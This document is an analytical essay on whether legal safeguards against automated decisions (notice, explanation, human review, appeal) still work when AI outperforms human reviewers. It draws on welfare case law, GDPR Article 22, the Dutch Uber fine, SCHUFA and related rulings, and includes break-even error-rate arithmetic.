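# Whether Notice, Explanation, Human Review and Appeal Still Protect People When AI Outperforms the Reviewer

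## The four safeguards and what they assume about the reviewer

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make all or most of a decision about a person, such as whether to pay a benefit, grant a loan, invite someone to an interview or close an account. Since the 1970s, courts and legislatures in the United States and Europe have developed protections for people affected by such decisions, and four of them recur. *Notice* means telling a person that an automated system made or shaped a decision about them. An *explanation* is an account of how and why the system reached its result in that person's case. *Human review* means that a person with the power to change a system's output examines it, before or after it takes effect. An *appeal* is a challenge by the affected person that obliges someone to reconsider the decision.

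A refused benefit claim shows how the four safeguards fit together. A woman with a damaged spine applies for a disability benefit. The agency's software compares her claim with payroll records, finds thirty hours of paid work a week in March, and refuses the claim. The agency writes to tell her that a computer assessed the claim (notice) and that the March wages were the reason for the refusal (explanation). She has never heard of the employer. A caseworker who opens the file can see that the payroll entry has someone else's date of birth and reverse the refusal (human review). If no caseworker looks at the file, she can write to the agency and require it to do so (appeal).

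All of this works because a sensible person can recognise the mistake on sight. Suppose that a model trained on several hundred thousand medical files estimates her chance of returning to work within a year at 83%, and that its forecasts are right more often than those of the agency's own doctors. The letter, the file and the right to write in are still there, but it is much less clear what the caseworker should do with them. The *competence gap* is the amount by which a system's accuracy on a task exceeds that of the person reviewing it. The four safeguards developed when the reviewer was usually the more accurate of the two.

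### From welfare hearings to Article 22

In American law, these safeguards were developed for decisions made by clerks, before computers were involved. In the late 1960s, a New York City caseworker who doubted a family's eligibility for welfare could refer the case to a supervisor, who sent the family a letter giving reasons. The recipient had seven days to ask a higher official to review the record and could add a written statement, but could not appear in person. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court held this procedure unconstitutional. The majority required the agency, before stopping payments, to give timely notice with its reasons and let the recipient speak, question adverse witnesses and bring a lawyer. An impartial official who took no part in the original decision must then decide on the evidence heard and give reasons.

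The justices wrote that recipients were contesting terminations that rested on "incorrect or misleading factual premises" or on misapplied rules. The city had stopped Juan DeJesus's payments because he refused treatment for drug addiction, but he said he did not use drugs. Altagracia Guzman feared losing hers for not helping the city sue her estranged husband, under a policy that she argued did not apply to her. A reviewer of ordinary ability can settle disputes like these with a fair hearing and a second look at the file.

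Six years later, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) turned the question into something close to a cost-benefit test. A state agency had concluded from medical reports that Mr Eldridge was no longer disabled, and he wanted a hearing before his payments ended. The Court weighed three factors: the private interest at stake; the risk that existing procedures take it away by mistake, together with the probable value of additional safeguards; and the government's interest, including cost. It decided against him, largely because the evidence consisted of written medical reports and a full hearing was available afterwards. Justice Brennan noted in dissent that the family had meanwhile lost its home to foreclosure and was sleeping in one bed. The majority wrote that procedural rules are "shaped by the risk of error inherent in the truth-finding process" across the general run of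 cases. If so, a very accurate machine weakens the constitutional argument for a hearing, at least on the second factor.

In Europe, the safeguards grew out of data protection law. *The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions* (Djeffal, 2020) traces the rule to a French scandal over SAFARI, a government plan to link everything it held on each citizen through a single identifier. Under the law that followed in 1978, administrative and private decisions that assess a person's behaviour could not be based solely on an automated profile. For courts, the legislators left out the word "sole", so judges could not base such a decision on a profile at all. The legislators conceded that human decisions might be fallible, but they worried about a "flight from responsibility in the face of the computer".

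The European Union generalised the French idea in Article 15 of its 1995 Data Protection Directive. Bygrave (2000), in *Minding the machine*, found two main concerns in the European Commission's drafting papers. The first was that institutions that decide from a person's "data shadow" leave that person no way to influence the outcome. The second was that computer output has an "apparently objective and incontrovertible character", so a human decision-maker may give it too much weight. This is an early description of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. The Commission was concerned that a reviewer would fail to use her judgment, not with whether her judgment would improve on the machine's.

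Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in application since May 2018, carries forward the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) lists the exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must offer at least human intervention, a chance to express a point of view and a way to contest the result. The European Parliament's 2014 draft, which Djeffal reprints, covered decisions based "solely or predominantly" on automated processing and required a human assessment followed by an explanation. The final compromise dropped both the word "predominantly" and that requirement. The United Kingdom has since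 loosened its version, and from February 2026 permits most significant automated decisions, subject to safeguards.

Because of the word "solely", much depends on what the human does, and this was the deciding issue in the enforcement case over Uber's driver suspensions. Yet Article 22 sets no standard for how well the human must judge. Bygrave did find one requirement that decision-makers understand the logic of an automated decision. He found it in the Directive's neighbouring right to know that logic, because an organisation can disclose only a logic that its own decision-makers can follow. That requirement was modest for the rules used in credit scoring in 2000.

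### What the safeguards are for

*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) argues that policymakers should decide why they want a person in an automated system before putting one there, and distinguishes nine roles that person might play. Most arguments for notice, explanation, review and appeal rely on four purposes: correcting errors, treating the affected person with respect, holding someone answerable, and showing an institution where it fails.

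Correcting errors is the purpose weighed under *Mathews*, and the one that a competence gap threatens directly. If the reviewer and the machine look at the same evidence, the reviewer corrects more errors than she introduces only if she is right in most of her disagreements with the machine. New evidence can make her right more often, even if her judgment is no better than the machine's. American disability appeals ran on an open file, so claimants could add material at any stage, and fresh medical examinations took place in roughly 30% to 40% of appealed cases in fiscal 1973. An official who reversed a refusal after reading a new X-ray had more evidence than the first decision-maker, not better judgment. The woman with the stray payroll entry can also add evidence, since she knows whether she worked in March and the software has only the record.

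Treating people with respect depends less on the reviewer's accuracy. *Goldberg* connected welfare hearings with a national commitment to "the dignity and well-being of all persons", and Bygrave thought that being judged by a machine could in some circumstances insult a person's dignity whatever the result. An official who meets the claimant, gives her the real reasons and answers her objections does something worthwhile even if the official's own forecasts are worse than the software's. But a hearing that could never alter the outcome is a courtesy at best, so the official needs the authority to act on what the claimant says and enough understanding to notice when it matters, though not the ability to predict better than the model.

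Answerability, the French concern of 1978, requires a named person with the power to refuse, but the wrong person can be blamed. Crootof, Kaminski and Price recall that Boeing first blamed the pilots for the two 737 Max crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. Investigators later found a design flaw in the automated flight-control system and established that the company had misled the regulator about it. A caseworker who signs forecasts she cannot evaluate could be wrongly blamed in much the same way. Someone can still be answerable for a system that outperforms every reviewer, but it makes more sense to choose the person who selected the system and could withdraw it.

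The fourth purpose depends least on skill in judging individual cases. In Idaho, adults with developmental disabilities challenged cuts to care budgets that a state software tool had calculated. Rane (2025), in *Position*, recounts that the court in *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016) faulted the notices, which made it very hard to determine why a budget had fallen. The case also revealed that the tool's makers had built it on 733 data points after discarding over half of the records, and that by the state's own estimate it would give 15% of people too little. The state had not done the annual recalculations it admitted were necessary. Finding these problems required people who could complain, a court that made the state open its records, and some independent way to tell what an adequate budget was, but nobody had to set a better budget for any individual claimant.

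### Too little time or too little skill

Reviewers fail for different reasons, which need different remedies. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) describes Avola, a decision tool whose entry in a public algorithm register gives caseworkers the final say. A civil-society worker who took part in the research pointed out that caseworkers might not have time to disagree with the tool, and that those who departed from its recommendation had to write a justification for quality-assurance staff to inspect. The register entry could not show either constraint. These caseworkers may be able to spot a bad refusal but lack the time and, in practice, the authority to act on it. Most of this could be fixed by adding staff, providing fuller files and ending the practice of requiring a written justification only for disagreement.

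These measures would not help a caseworker who already has enough time, every document and a supportive manager, but still forecasts recovery less well than the model. Hiring more such caseworkers would only produce more forecasts that are worse than the model's. Crootof, Kaminski and Price call it a tautological challenge to rely on people to monitor systems built to improve on human performance. Training helps only as far as human ability allows, and automation tends to erode that ability because staff who no longer make the decisions lose practice.

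An organisation can find out which problem it has by measuring each condition of effective review separately. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which deals with AI that writes and tests software, proposes an indicator for each. The indicator for time is the median review time compared with the time available, and the indicator for information is an audit of decision records for missing fields. Competence means being able to do the task unaided, and is measured by how many deliberately planted faults the reviewer catches without help. The paper also notes that an operator who never overrides a machine with known errors "is not reviewing, whatever the process document says". However, frequent overrides prove very little about competence, as the arithmetic below shows.

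### When checking is easier than deciding

A weaker judge can sometimes improve on a stronger one, because checking an answer is often easier than producing it. A caseworker deciding the disability claim from scratch must collect wages, medical reports and rules and weigh them together. If she is checking the refusal instead, she can start with the premise it depends on, that the claimant worked thirty hours in March, which spares her most of the searching. If that premise is false, the refusal is unsupported. The mistakes at issue in *Goldberg*, a wrong fact or a rule applied to the wrong case, can be found this way.

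The 83% forecast gives her nothing like that to check. It combines many weak signals, none of them decisive. Unless she waits a year, the main way to test it is to make another forecast, so checking requires the same skill in which she is weaker than the AI. Omissions are also hard to check, because nothing in the file points to the X-ray that nobody requested. An explanation restores some of the advantage of checking over deciding if it is *faithful*, meaning that it reports what actually produced the output. If it is merely plausible, the reviewer ends up verifying premises that played no part.

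Greater accuracy can also make review harder. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), on supervising AI output in fields where mistakes have serious consequences, notes that human inspectors miss rare targets disproportionately often, so the cost of verifying output can rise as the output improves. It cites work by Bastani and Cachon showing that the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant goes up as the AI gets better. A caseworker checking fifty refusals has a duller and in some ways harder job when one is wrong than when ten are.

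### The break-even error rate

Simple arithmetic shows what these points add up to. It applies to a reviewer whose part is, in the terms of *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), purely corrective: the system produces a decision by default, and she can confirm, modify or veto it. Let the system get a share *e* of its decisions wrong. The reviewer repairs a share *c* of the wrong decisions and wrongly overturns a share *w* of the correct ones. Review then raises overall accuracy only if

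*c·e > w·(1 − e)*, which is the same as *e > w/(c + w)*.

The right-hand side of the second inequality is the *break-even error rate*. If the AI's error rate is lower than this, the reviewer overturns more correct decisions than wrong ones. A reviewer who catches half of all errors (*c* = 50%) and overturns one correct decision in twenty (*w* = 5%) has a break-even rate of 0.05/0.55, or about 9.1%.

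| System's error rate | Errors repaired per 100 decisions | Correct decisions spoiled per 100 | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 | 4 | +6 |
| 10% | 5 | 4.5 | +0.5 |
| 2% | 1 | 4.9 | −3.9 |

Only the machine improves from row to row; the reviewer's ability stays the same. In the last row she reverses 5.9 of every hundred decisions, and about five in six of those reversals are mistakes. The agency could easily mistake this for vigorous oversight, because a count of reversals doesn't show which ones corrected errors and which introduced them. Telling them apart requires *ground truth*, the correct answer to each decision, which for many decisions arrives late or never.

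Lowering the damage rate *w* reduces this reviewer's break-even rate more than catching more errors does. If she caught every error but still overturned 5% of correct decisions, her break-even rate would fall only to about 4.8%, and she would still do harm at *e* = 2%. If she kept catching half the errors but cut *w* to 1%, it would fall to just under 2%. A reviewer who rarely overturns correct decisions can therefore help without being the better judge overall. If she instead ignores the machine and decides every case afresh, accuracy after review is her own accuracy. The net effect is then the competence gap with its sign reversed, so she helps only if she is more accurate than the machine.

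Some models of human review omit *w*. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) explicitly assumes that reviewers are always correct, so the break-even rate is zero and extra review seems harmless however accurate the machine is. By contrast, *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which came out of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and others, counts oversight as effective only if it also reduces the risks that human intervention introduces. *READY or Not* (2026), on deploying AI agents in companies, treats the success rate of review as something to measure or state as an explicit assumption.

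People may do worse than the 5% in the example. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), participants tried to detect deception with help from a model that was 90% accurate, but they were only 76% accurate themselves. To lose 14 points, they must have rejected at least about 15% of the model's correct judgments, and more if they corrected any of its errors. Lie detection is notoriously hard for humans, so this result is probably near the bad end of the range. Measurements of doctors checking diagnostic AI are closer to the decisions the law is concerned with.

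The formula makes two simplifications that bias its result in opposite directions. One is that it treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, whereas *Goldberg* put the recipient's subsistence above the state's risk of paying someone ineligible. If refusing an entitled person does five times the harm of paying an unentitled one, the break-even rate for reviewing refusals drops from 9.1% to about 2%. Review can therefore be worthwhile even when it reduces the number of correct decisions.

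The formula also omits the cost of review, which *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) adds. Review is worthwhile only if it reduces the error rate by more than the cost of a review divided by the loss from an error. In the first row of the table, review reduces the error rate from 20% to 14%, so it is worthwhile only if a review costs less than 6% of the loss from an error.

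Holding *c* fixed is the more serious simplification. As a system improves, its obvious errors tend to disappear first, and those are the ones that a caseworker catches. The remaining errors are rarer and subtler. If *c* falls from 50% to 20% while *w* stays at 5%, the break-even rate rises from 9.1% to 20%, even as the system's actual error rate falls.

### How appeals change the arithmetic

An agency does not have to review every decision. People contest decisions they believe are wrong, and if they can recognize errors better than chance, contested decisions will contain a higher share of errors than the rest. Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions and gets 200 of them (2%) wrong. A thousand people appeal, and 100 of them are right to. Errors then make up 10% of the contested decisions, and the same reviewer corrects 50 wrong decisions and overturns 45 right ones, a net gain of 0.5 correct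 decisions per hundred reviewed. If she reviewed all 10,000, she would correct 100 and wrongly overturn 490. However, reviewing only contested decisions leaves the other 100 errors in place.

The litigants in *Mathews* argued over this selection effect. Supporters of Eldridge pointed out that officials had reversed 58.6% of appealed reconsideration decisions, which makes the system look unreliable. The Court preferred to measure reversals as a share of all denials of benefits, which gave 12.2%, or 3.3% excluding those the agency made at the quick reconsideration stage. Both figures can be accurate, since an agency may be right about most people and wrong about many of those who keep appealing. Not every reversal revealed an earlier mistake, because claimants could submit new evidence during the process.

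Software can also concentrate errors in the cases a reviewer sees. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates a system that flags suspect cases in the main American food-benefit programme and assumes that 80% of its flags point to real errors. In every hundred cases flagged at that rate, even the reviewer in the example would correct 40 and spoil one. The simulated results still depend on reviewers' skill. When reviewers correct 60% of real flagged errors instead of all of them, the number of jurisdictions that reach the payment-error target under combined AI and ordinary review falls from 27 to 24. If the software cannot detect a type of error, it will not flag those errors for review, however well it detects other types.

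An appeal can catch errors that no software flags, but only if the claimant is able to appeal. *Goldberg* quotes an observation that appealing takes "a degree of security, awareness, tenacity, and ability which few dependent people have". In Idaho, according to Rane, 39% of the people subject to the budget tool had no legal guardian to help them appeal. Much of the value of notice and explanation is that they let people judge whether they have a case. But the competence gap affects claimants too. The woman with the damaged spine knows that she did not work in March. She does not know whether she will recover within a year, and she cannot tell from a letter giving a probability of 83% whether the model has made a mistake. If people who were rightly refused appeal at the same rate as people who were wrongly refused, only 2% of the contested decisions are wrong, the same rate as in every other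 group, and reviewing them reduces the number of correct decisions by 3.9 in every hundred.

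## Uber's automated driver suspensions and the rule of meaningful human review

A suspended Uber driver is often better placed to appeal than the disability claimant with the 83% forecast, because he knows why he left the direct route on a particular trip and the software has only the record that he did. According to the Dutch data protection authority, Uber suspended drivers between 2018 and 2022 without first hearing their side.

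Uber's systems looked for signs of fraud, such as drivers seeming to take unnecessary detours to inflate fares or to accept trips they did not intend to complete (Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). A fraud flag temporarily suspended the driver's account. Low customer ratings could also lead to a temporary suspension and, if they persisted, to a permanent one. Drivers earned nothing through Uber while suspended.

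In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights association, took the drivers' 171 complaints to the French data protection regulator, the CNIL. Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam, so under the GDPR the Dutch authority led the investigation. In August 2026 it fined Uber €824,990,000. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* lists two violations: Uber made fully automated decisions about drivers, and it did not tell them enough about this. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) describes a "complete absence of human intervention" in the suspensions. The fine is about 1.85% of Uber's 2025 turnover, and the GDPR allows up to 4%. Uber has stopped the practices and appealed, and no court has yet given a final ruling.

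Uber disputes the facts and the size of the fine. It told Reuters that fraud suspensions were usually brief, that a human reviewed any permanent deactivation for fraud, and that it had never automated a permanent deactivation of any kind. The authority maintains that software permanently removed some drivers with low ratings. In a statement carried by ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026), Uber said that the authority had examined "historic policies that were discontinued years ago" and that drivers can now appeal.

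Uber also argued that few people were affected, since it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021. That figure leaves out temporary suspensions for suspected fraud. It also weakens any argument that human review would have been impractical, because 126 cases a year is only two or three a week across Europe. *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, as saying, "These decisions should have been looked at first by a human being."

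### What Article 22 requires

Article 22 of the GDPR applies to decisions about a person that rest solely on automated processing and have a legal or similarly significant effect on that person. Automated processing includes *profiling*, the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics. Cutting off a driver's income easily counts as a significant effect, and the argument in Uber's case is mostly about whether the decision was solely automated.

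If all three conditions hold, the decision is unlawful unless one of the article's exceptions applies. The regulators read the contract exception narrowly, so an automated decision is not "necessary" if the company has another effective method that intrudes less on privacy. A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must still provide the safeguards in Article 22(3), including human intervention. If a statute authorises the decision, the statute itself must provide suitable safeguards.

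Article 22 does not apply if a person is meaningfully involved before the decision, because the decision is then not solely automated. If software decides alone under the contract or consent exception, a person must be available afterwards to reconsider the result.

Guidelines that European data protection regulators revised in 2018 explain what counts as human involvement in a decision. Metikoš (2023) summarises the rule in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a Dutch case note: the involvement must be more than symbolic, and the person must have both the authority and the competence to change the decision. Under the guidelines, an employee who routinely applies the software's output without influencing the result does not count. Anyone reviewing a decision afterwards should thoroughly assess all the relevant data, including anything new that the affected person provides. "Competence" here means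 being able to assess a case and change its outcome. The guidelines set no level of accuracy and do not compare the reviewer with the software.

### Two employees in Kraków

Dutch judges applied this rule to Uber several years before the fine, in a case about accounts closed for fraud. Uber had sent four drivers messages saying that their accounts were permanently closed. The company told the court that software only raised the first signal, and that a specialised team in Kraków then investigated under internal protocols. It said two of the team's employees had to agree before an account was closed. In March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted this explanation and, the law firm De Clercq reports, found that there had been meaningful human involvement.

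The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a different view in April 2023. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's commentary, says the court ruled for three of the four drivers. Uber had not shown how its employees influenced the outcome, and there was no sign that anyone had contacted these three or heard their side. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the ruling, the court also had no examples or figures of the Kraków team speaking to a suspended driver before deciding whether to remove him. Uber had therefore not shown that the review was much more than a "purely symbolic act".

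The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed him before closing his account. The court found that the interview made it plausible that a person had really been involved.

Some summaries overstate the ruling. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports that the court found the reviews were only symbolic, whereas the other accounts say that Uber did not support its claim about its reviewers. The court looked for signs that the Kraków employees could have reached a different answer, and a conversation with the driver was the best sign available. It neither found nor needed to find that the employees were bad at recognising fraud.

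The interview also reduced the fourth driver's legal protection. Once a court accepts that a person was meaningfully involved in a decision, Article 22 and its safeguards in Article 22(3) no longer apply. The court applied the same condition to the right to information about the decision's logic. Metikoš objects that people also need an explanation when a human formally makes the decision but an algorithm plays a crucial part in it. A company can reduce its legal duties to a driver by adding a reviewer, even if the reviewer doesn't improve the decision.

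### When the human relies on a score

Companies could also try to avoid Article 22 by splitting the work, with one firm producing a score and another making the decision. The EU's Court of Justice dealt with this in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit-scoring agency. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA about the score behind the refusal. SCHUFA replied that it only supplied a probability and that the lender made the decision.

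The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to grant the contract. In this case, a poor score almost always led to a refusal. The judges worried about a gap in protection if only the lender's step counted as a decision. The agency that knew how the score worked would then owe the applicant nothing under Article 22, and the lender would have little to tell her.

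If a model predicts default more accurately than any loan officer, a good officer will rarely depart from its score. The lender will then be drawing strongly on the score, so under *SCHUFA* the officers' reasonable behaviour would bring more decisions under Article 22. Applicants benefit because they gain the right to contest the result, but the ruling does not explain how the person who hears the challenge could improve on the score.

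### Why human review suits Uber's system

The software that suspended drivers used trip and rating data, which omit many of the facts that could clear a driver. A driver may have taken a detour because a road was closed or the passenger asked to stop at a pharmacy. A faulty phone may have caused a pattern of abandoned trips. If two people have been sharing an account, which is itself a breach of the rules, the driver Uber accuses of fraud may not have been driving. One passenger angry about a cancelled trip may have persuaded friends to leave bad ratings.

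A reviewer can find out about most of this by asking the driver. She no longer relies on the GPS trace alone, so she does not have to be better than the software at recognising fraud from it. If the driver has a message from the passenger asking for the stop, the accusation fails, and seeing why takes no special skill. The interview makes her more likely to catch a wrongful suspension. It should also make her less likely to reinstate someone who deserved suspension, because she can ask for proof and compare his story with the record. The rates at which she does these two things determine the break-even error rate.

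This is also a good reason for the court's concern with whether Uber spoke to the drivers. Two employees in Kraków who looked at the same data as the software, under a protocol based on the same suspicions, would probably have repeated many of its mistakes. Requiring both to agree helps only partly, since both could be unaware of the same fact.

The timing of human review could be more flexible than Verdier's remark suggests. If the software finds good evidence that a driver is defrauding passengers, suspending him immediately and calling him the same day may do less harm than waiting for a reviewer. A driver who loses three weeks' income before anyone reads his reply has a much stronger complaint, even if Uber eventually reinstates him. The text of Article 22 does not distinguish between the two cases, although a very short suspension might not be significant enough to meet the third condition.

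### If the software had all the evidence

Suppose instead that the software has the road closures, the passengers' messages and a face check showing who was driving. Before suspending a driver, it asks for his side and takes the answer into account. Suppose also that it makes fewer mistakes than any reviewer Uber could hire, including those who interview the driver themselves.

The legal analysis would hardly change if the software outperformed a human reviewer. Uber would still be using software alone to make a decision that significantly affects the driver. Letting the driver give his point of view would not fix this, because Article 22 of the GDPR also requires human involvement. Uber could have a person review the case before the decision, or it could rely on the contract exception and offer human review afterwards.

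When a person reviews each case before the decision, it is hard to prove that she has any influence on it. If she follows the software every time because it is nearly always right, her record looks the same as that of someone who never opens the file. The easiest way for Uber to show her influence is to point to cases in which she overruled the software, but most of those would be mistakes. Say the software suspends 1,000 drivers and is wrong about 10. The reviewer in the break-even example, who catches half of all errors and overturns 5% of correct decisions, would reinstate five honest drivers and about fifty dishonest ones, raising the total number of errors from 10 to about 55. Someone could still defend this if they think that wrongly ending a livelihood is more than ten times as bad as letting a cheat keep driving.

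Uber might instead satisfy a court with interview notes and a reviewer who always agreed with the software. The fourth driver's case suggests this could work, because his interview counted as evidence of human involvement even though he lost his account. Such a reviewer would not make decisions less accurate, but she would also correct no errors, and the driver would lose the protection of Article 22 and get only an interview in return.

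Review on request does somewhat better if honest drivers appeal more often than dishonest ones. But a dishonest driver also wants his account back and can tell the same story, which the software has already weighed against everything else. Unless the driver brings evidence the software didn't have, the reviewer must choose between the driver's story and the software's decision, and is less skilled than the software at making that choice.

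The law would still let the driver speak to a person with the power to reinstate him, and it would require someone at Uber to take responsibility for the outcome. Appeals could also reveal faults that affect many drivers. If forty drivers from one city complain in the week after a map update, a reviewer can work out that something has gone wrong with the maps, even if she is poor at judging individual files. She would need permission to report this to someone who can switch the system off, and Article 22 does not require Uber to give it.

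Uber would have trouble proving that its software was this good. Once it permanently deactivates a driver, there are no later trips to check the accusation against. If it counts a suspension as correct whenever a reviewer upholds it, the software's measured accuracy partly reflects how willing reviewers are to agree. A credible test would need cases with independent evidence, such as dashcam footage, and investigators who did not know the software's result.

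Accuracy is the wrong measure for the ratings rule. Software can calculate without error that a driver's average is below 4.5, but that leaves open whether 4.5 is a fair threshold and whether passengers mark down drivers for their accent. A better model of passenger ratings would not answer either question. These are choices about the rule, which someone at Uber has to make and defend to drivers as a group.

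Uber's pay and ride allocation systems already exceed human ability in one respect, because no dispatcher could match thousands of drivers and passengers every few seconds. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal treated some of these processes as automated decisions. WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, the summary of a class action against Uber, now argues that automated pay and allocation both violate Article 22. The foundation is asking the court to stop the practice and compensate the drivers. Its economists' preliminary estimate is that 48% of the drivers in a Dutch dataset ended up earning less per hour, losing an average of €7,508 a year. This estimate comes from one side of the dispute, and Uber can challenge it. If the loss is real, it comes from thousands of small decisions, so a reviewer who examined one ride offer would be unlikely to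 see it.

### How newer laws define the reviewer

The United Kingdom replaced its version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, in force since February 2026. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, and Article 22D allows the government to specify by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement. Article 22B keeps tight limits on automated decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. For most other decisions, Article 22C lets the company automate first if it informs the person and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Uber could therefore automate many suspensions in the UK and bring in a person only when a driver objects, and the articles do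 not specify how skilled that person must be.

California's privacy regulator defines human involvement in more detail. Under its rules on automated decision-making, which businesses must follow from January 2027, a human counts as involved only if they know how to interpret and use the system's output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The first requirement comes close to a standard of competence, but when the system is the better judge, a reviewer who properly understands its output would often be correct to leave the decision alone. She would know how often the software is right and how often she is right when she disagrees with it. The rules seem to allow this, since they require analysis and authority but don't require her to have changed anything.

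California has also legislated for workplaces. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a first attempt, SB 7, in October 2025. That bill would have required a reviewer to gather other relevant information, such as work product and witness interviews, before an employer relied mainly on software to dismiss someone. This was a sound idea because it pushed the reviewer towards evidence that the software might lack. Newsom signed its successor, SB 947, in September 2026. It takes effect in July 2027 and also requires human involvement when employers use these systems to discipline or dismiss workers.

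Colorado's 2024 AI Act gave people a right to appeal adverse decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing, with human review "if technically feasible". That wording made review depend on whether a company could arrange it, and set no standard for its quality. The legislature delayed the Act and then, in May 2026, replaced it with a narrower law that keeps a form of human review after an adverse decision and is due to take effect in January 2027.

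For drivers in the EU, the Platform Work Directive now supplements Article 22 with a more specific rule that a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a platform worker's account. Member states had to write the directive into national law by 2 December 2026. The directive also requires platforms to ensure that the people who oversee their automated systems have the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act uses similar language for high-risk systems.

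None of these laws addresses a reviewer who is less accurate than the system. Between them, they require reviewers to have authority, information, training and enough understanding to use the system's output, all of which would have helped Uber's drivers. But a company could meet all these requirements with a reviewer who makes the decisions worse, and it would have no duty to measure whether she did.

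### The proposal to amend Article 22

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. The proposal would have turned the right not to be subject to automated decisions into a list of circumstances in which companies may make them. It would also have let companies treat an automated decision as "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made the same decision. Uber would then have found it easier to rely on the contract exception, though the safeguards in Article 22(3) would have remained.

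The change met resistance among the member states. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, by a network of digital rights groups that opposed the proposal, reports that a first compromise draft in the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate, no longer contained the change. In mid-October, Rijo's *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (2026) reported that the proposal had not yet reached the negotiations in which the Council and the European Parliament settle a final text. The Council agreed its position on 21 October, according to its *Digital rulebook* (2026). The existing Article 22 remains in force until the two institutions adopt a common text, and the Dutch courts will apply it to Uber's appeal.

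## A refused phone contract and the right to an explanation

A person who wants to contest an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR first needs to know what she is contesting. The leading ruling on this is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). In that case, a mobile operator refused a €10-a-month phone contract to a customer, called CK in the court papers, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her as not creditworthy enough.

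CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The agency went to court, arguing that trade secrets excused it from telling her anything more. It had told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", and the score it disclosed to her indicated very good credit. This information suggested that she should have got the contract, so it did not explain why she was refused.

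An Austrian court ruled against the agency in 2019. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the agency had already done enough, although it had given CK nothing new. CK challenged that decision too, and the Vienna Administrative Court appointed an expert to determine what information she was entitled to. According to the expert, this included the data about her, the mathematical formula, the value the agency had assigned her on each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The agency would also have to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check this information.

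### What the Court of Justice required

The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice how much of this the GDPR requires. The judges held that CK has a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. She must be able to understand which of her data the agency used, and the agency must explain its system even if it is complicated. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The judges suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If the score she received differs from the one behind the refusal, the agency must explain the difference.

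The judges derived all this from the right to contest the decision, a right that is of little use to someone who does not understand the reasons for it. The standard is practical, but it does not fully settle another of the Vienna court's questions, whether CK must be able to verify that the explanation matches what the system did. The ruling confirms that she can check her personal data, but it does not adopt the expert's list or give her another way to test the explanation. She needed one more than most people, because the explanation she received did not fit the decision.

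The Court of Justice held that a company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. It also held that the GDPR does not allow a blanket rule like Austria's, which generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

An Austrian court applied the ruling in May 2025, in a case about a complaint from December 2018. PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* reports that the credit agency had denied making automated decisions, but it emerged during the proceedings that the agency had sent companies scores for the complainant indicating "very good creditworthiness". The agency claimed trade secrecy but never submitted the secret material, despite the court's repeated requests. The court gave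 it four weeks to provide a proper explanation.

### The Houston teachers' scores

An American court dealt with trade secrets differently. From 2011 to 2015, the Houston school district rated teachers partly with software from a private company, SAS. The software compared test-score growth among a teacher's students with the statewide average, and the district divided the result by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty. Teachers who scored below −2 received the lowest of five ratings. The district aimed to retain no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. The local teachers' union sued in 2014 on behalf of nine teachers (Education Week, 2017).

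SAS kept its method secret from both the teachers and the school district. In its *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas noted that the school district did not check the scores it received. The teachers' expert could not reproduce the scores, even with far more access to the code than any teacher would have. The school district also refused to correct individual mistakes promptly, because rerunning the analysis for one teacher would cost money and could change every other teacher's score.

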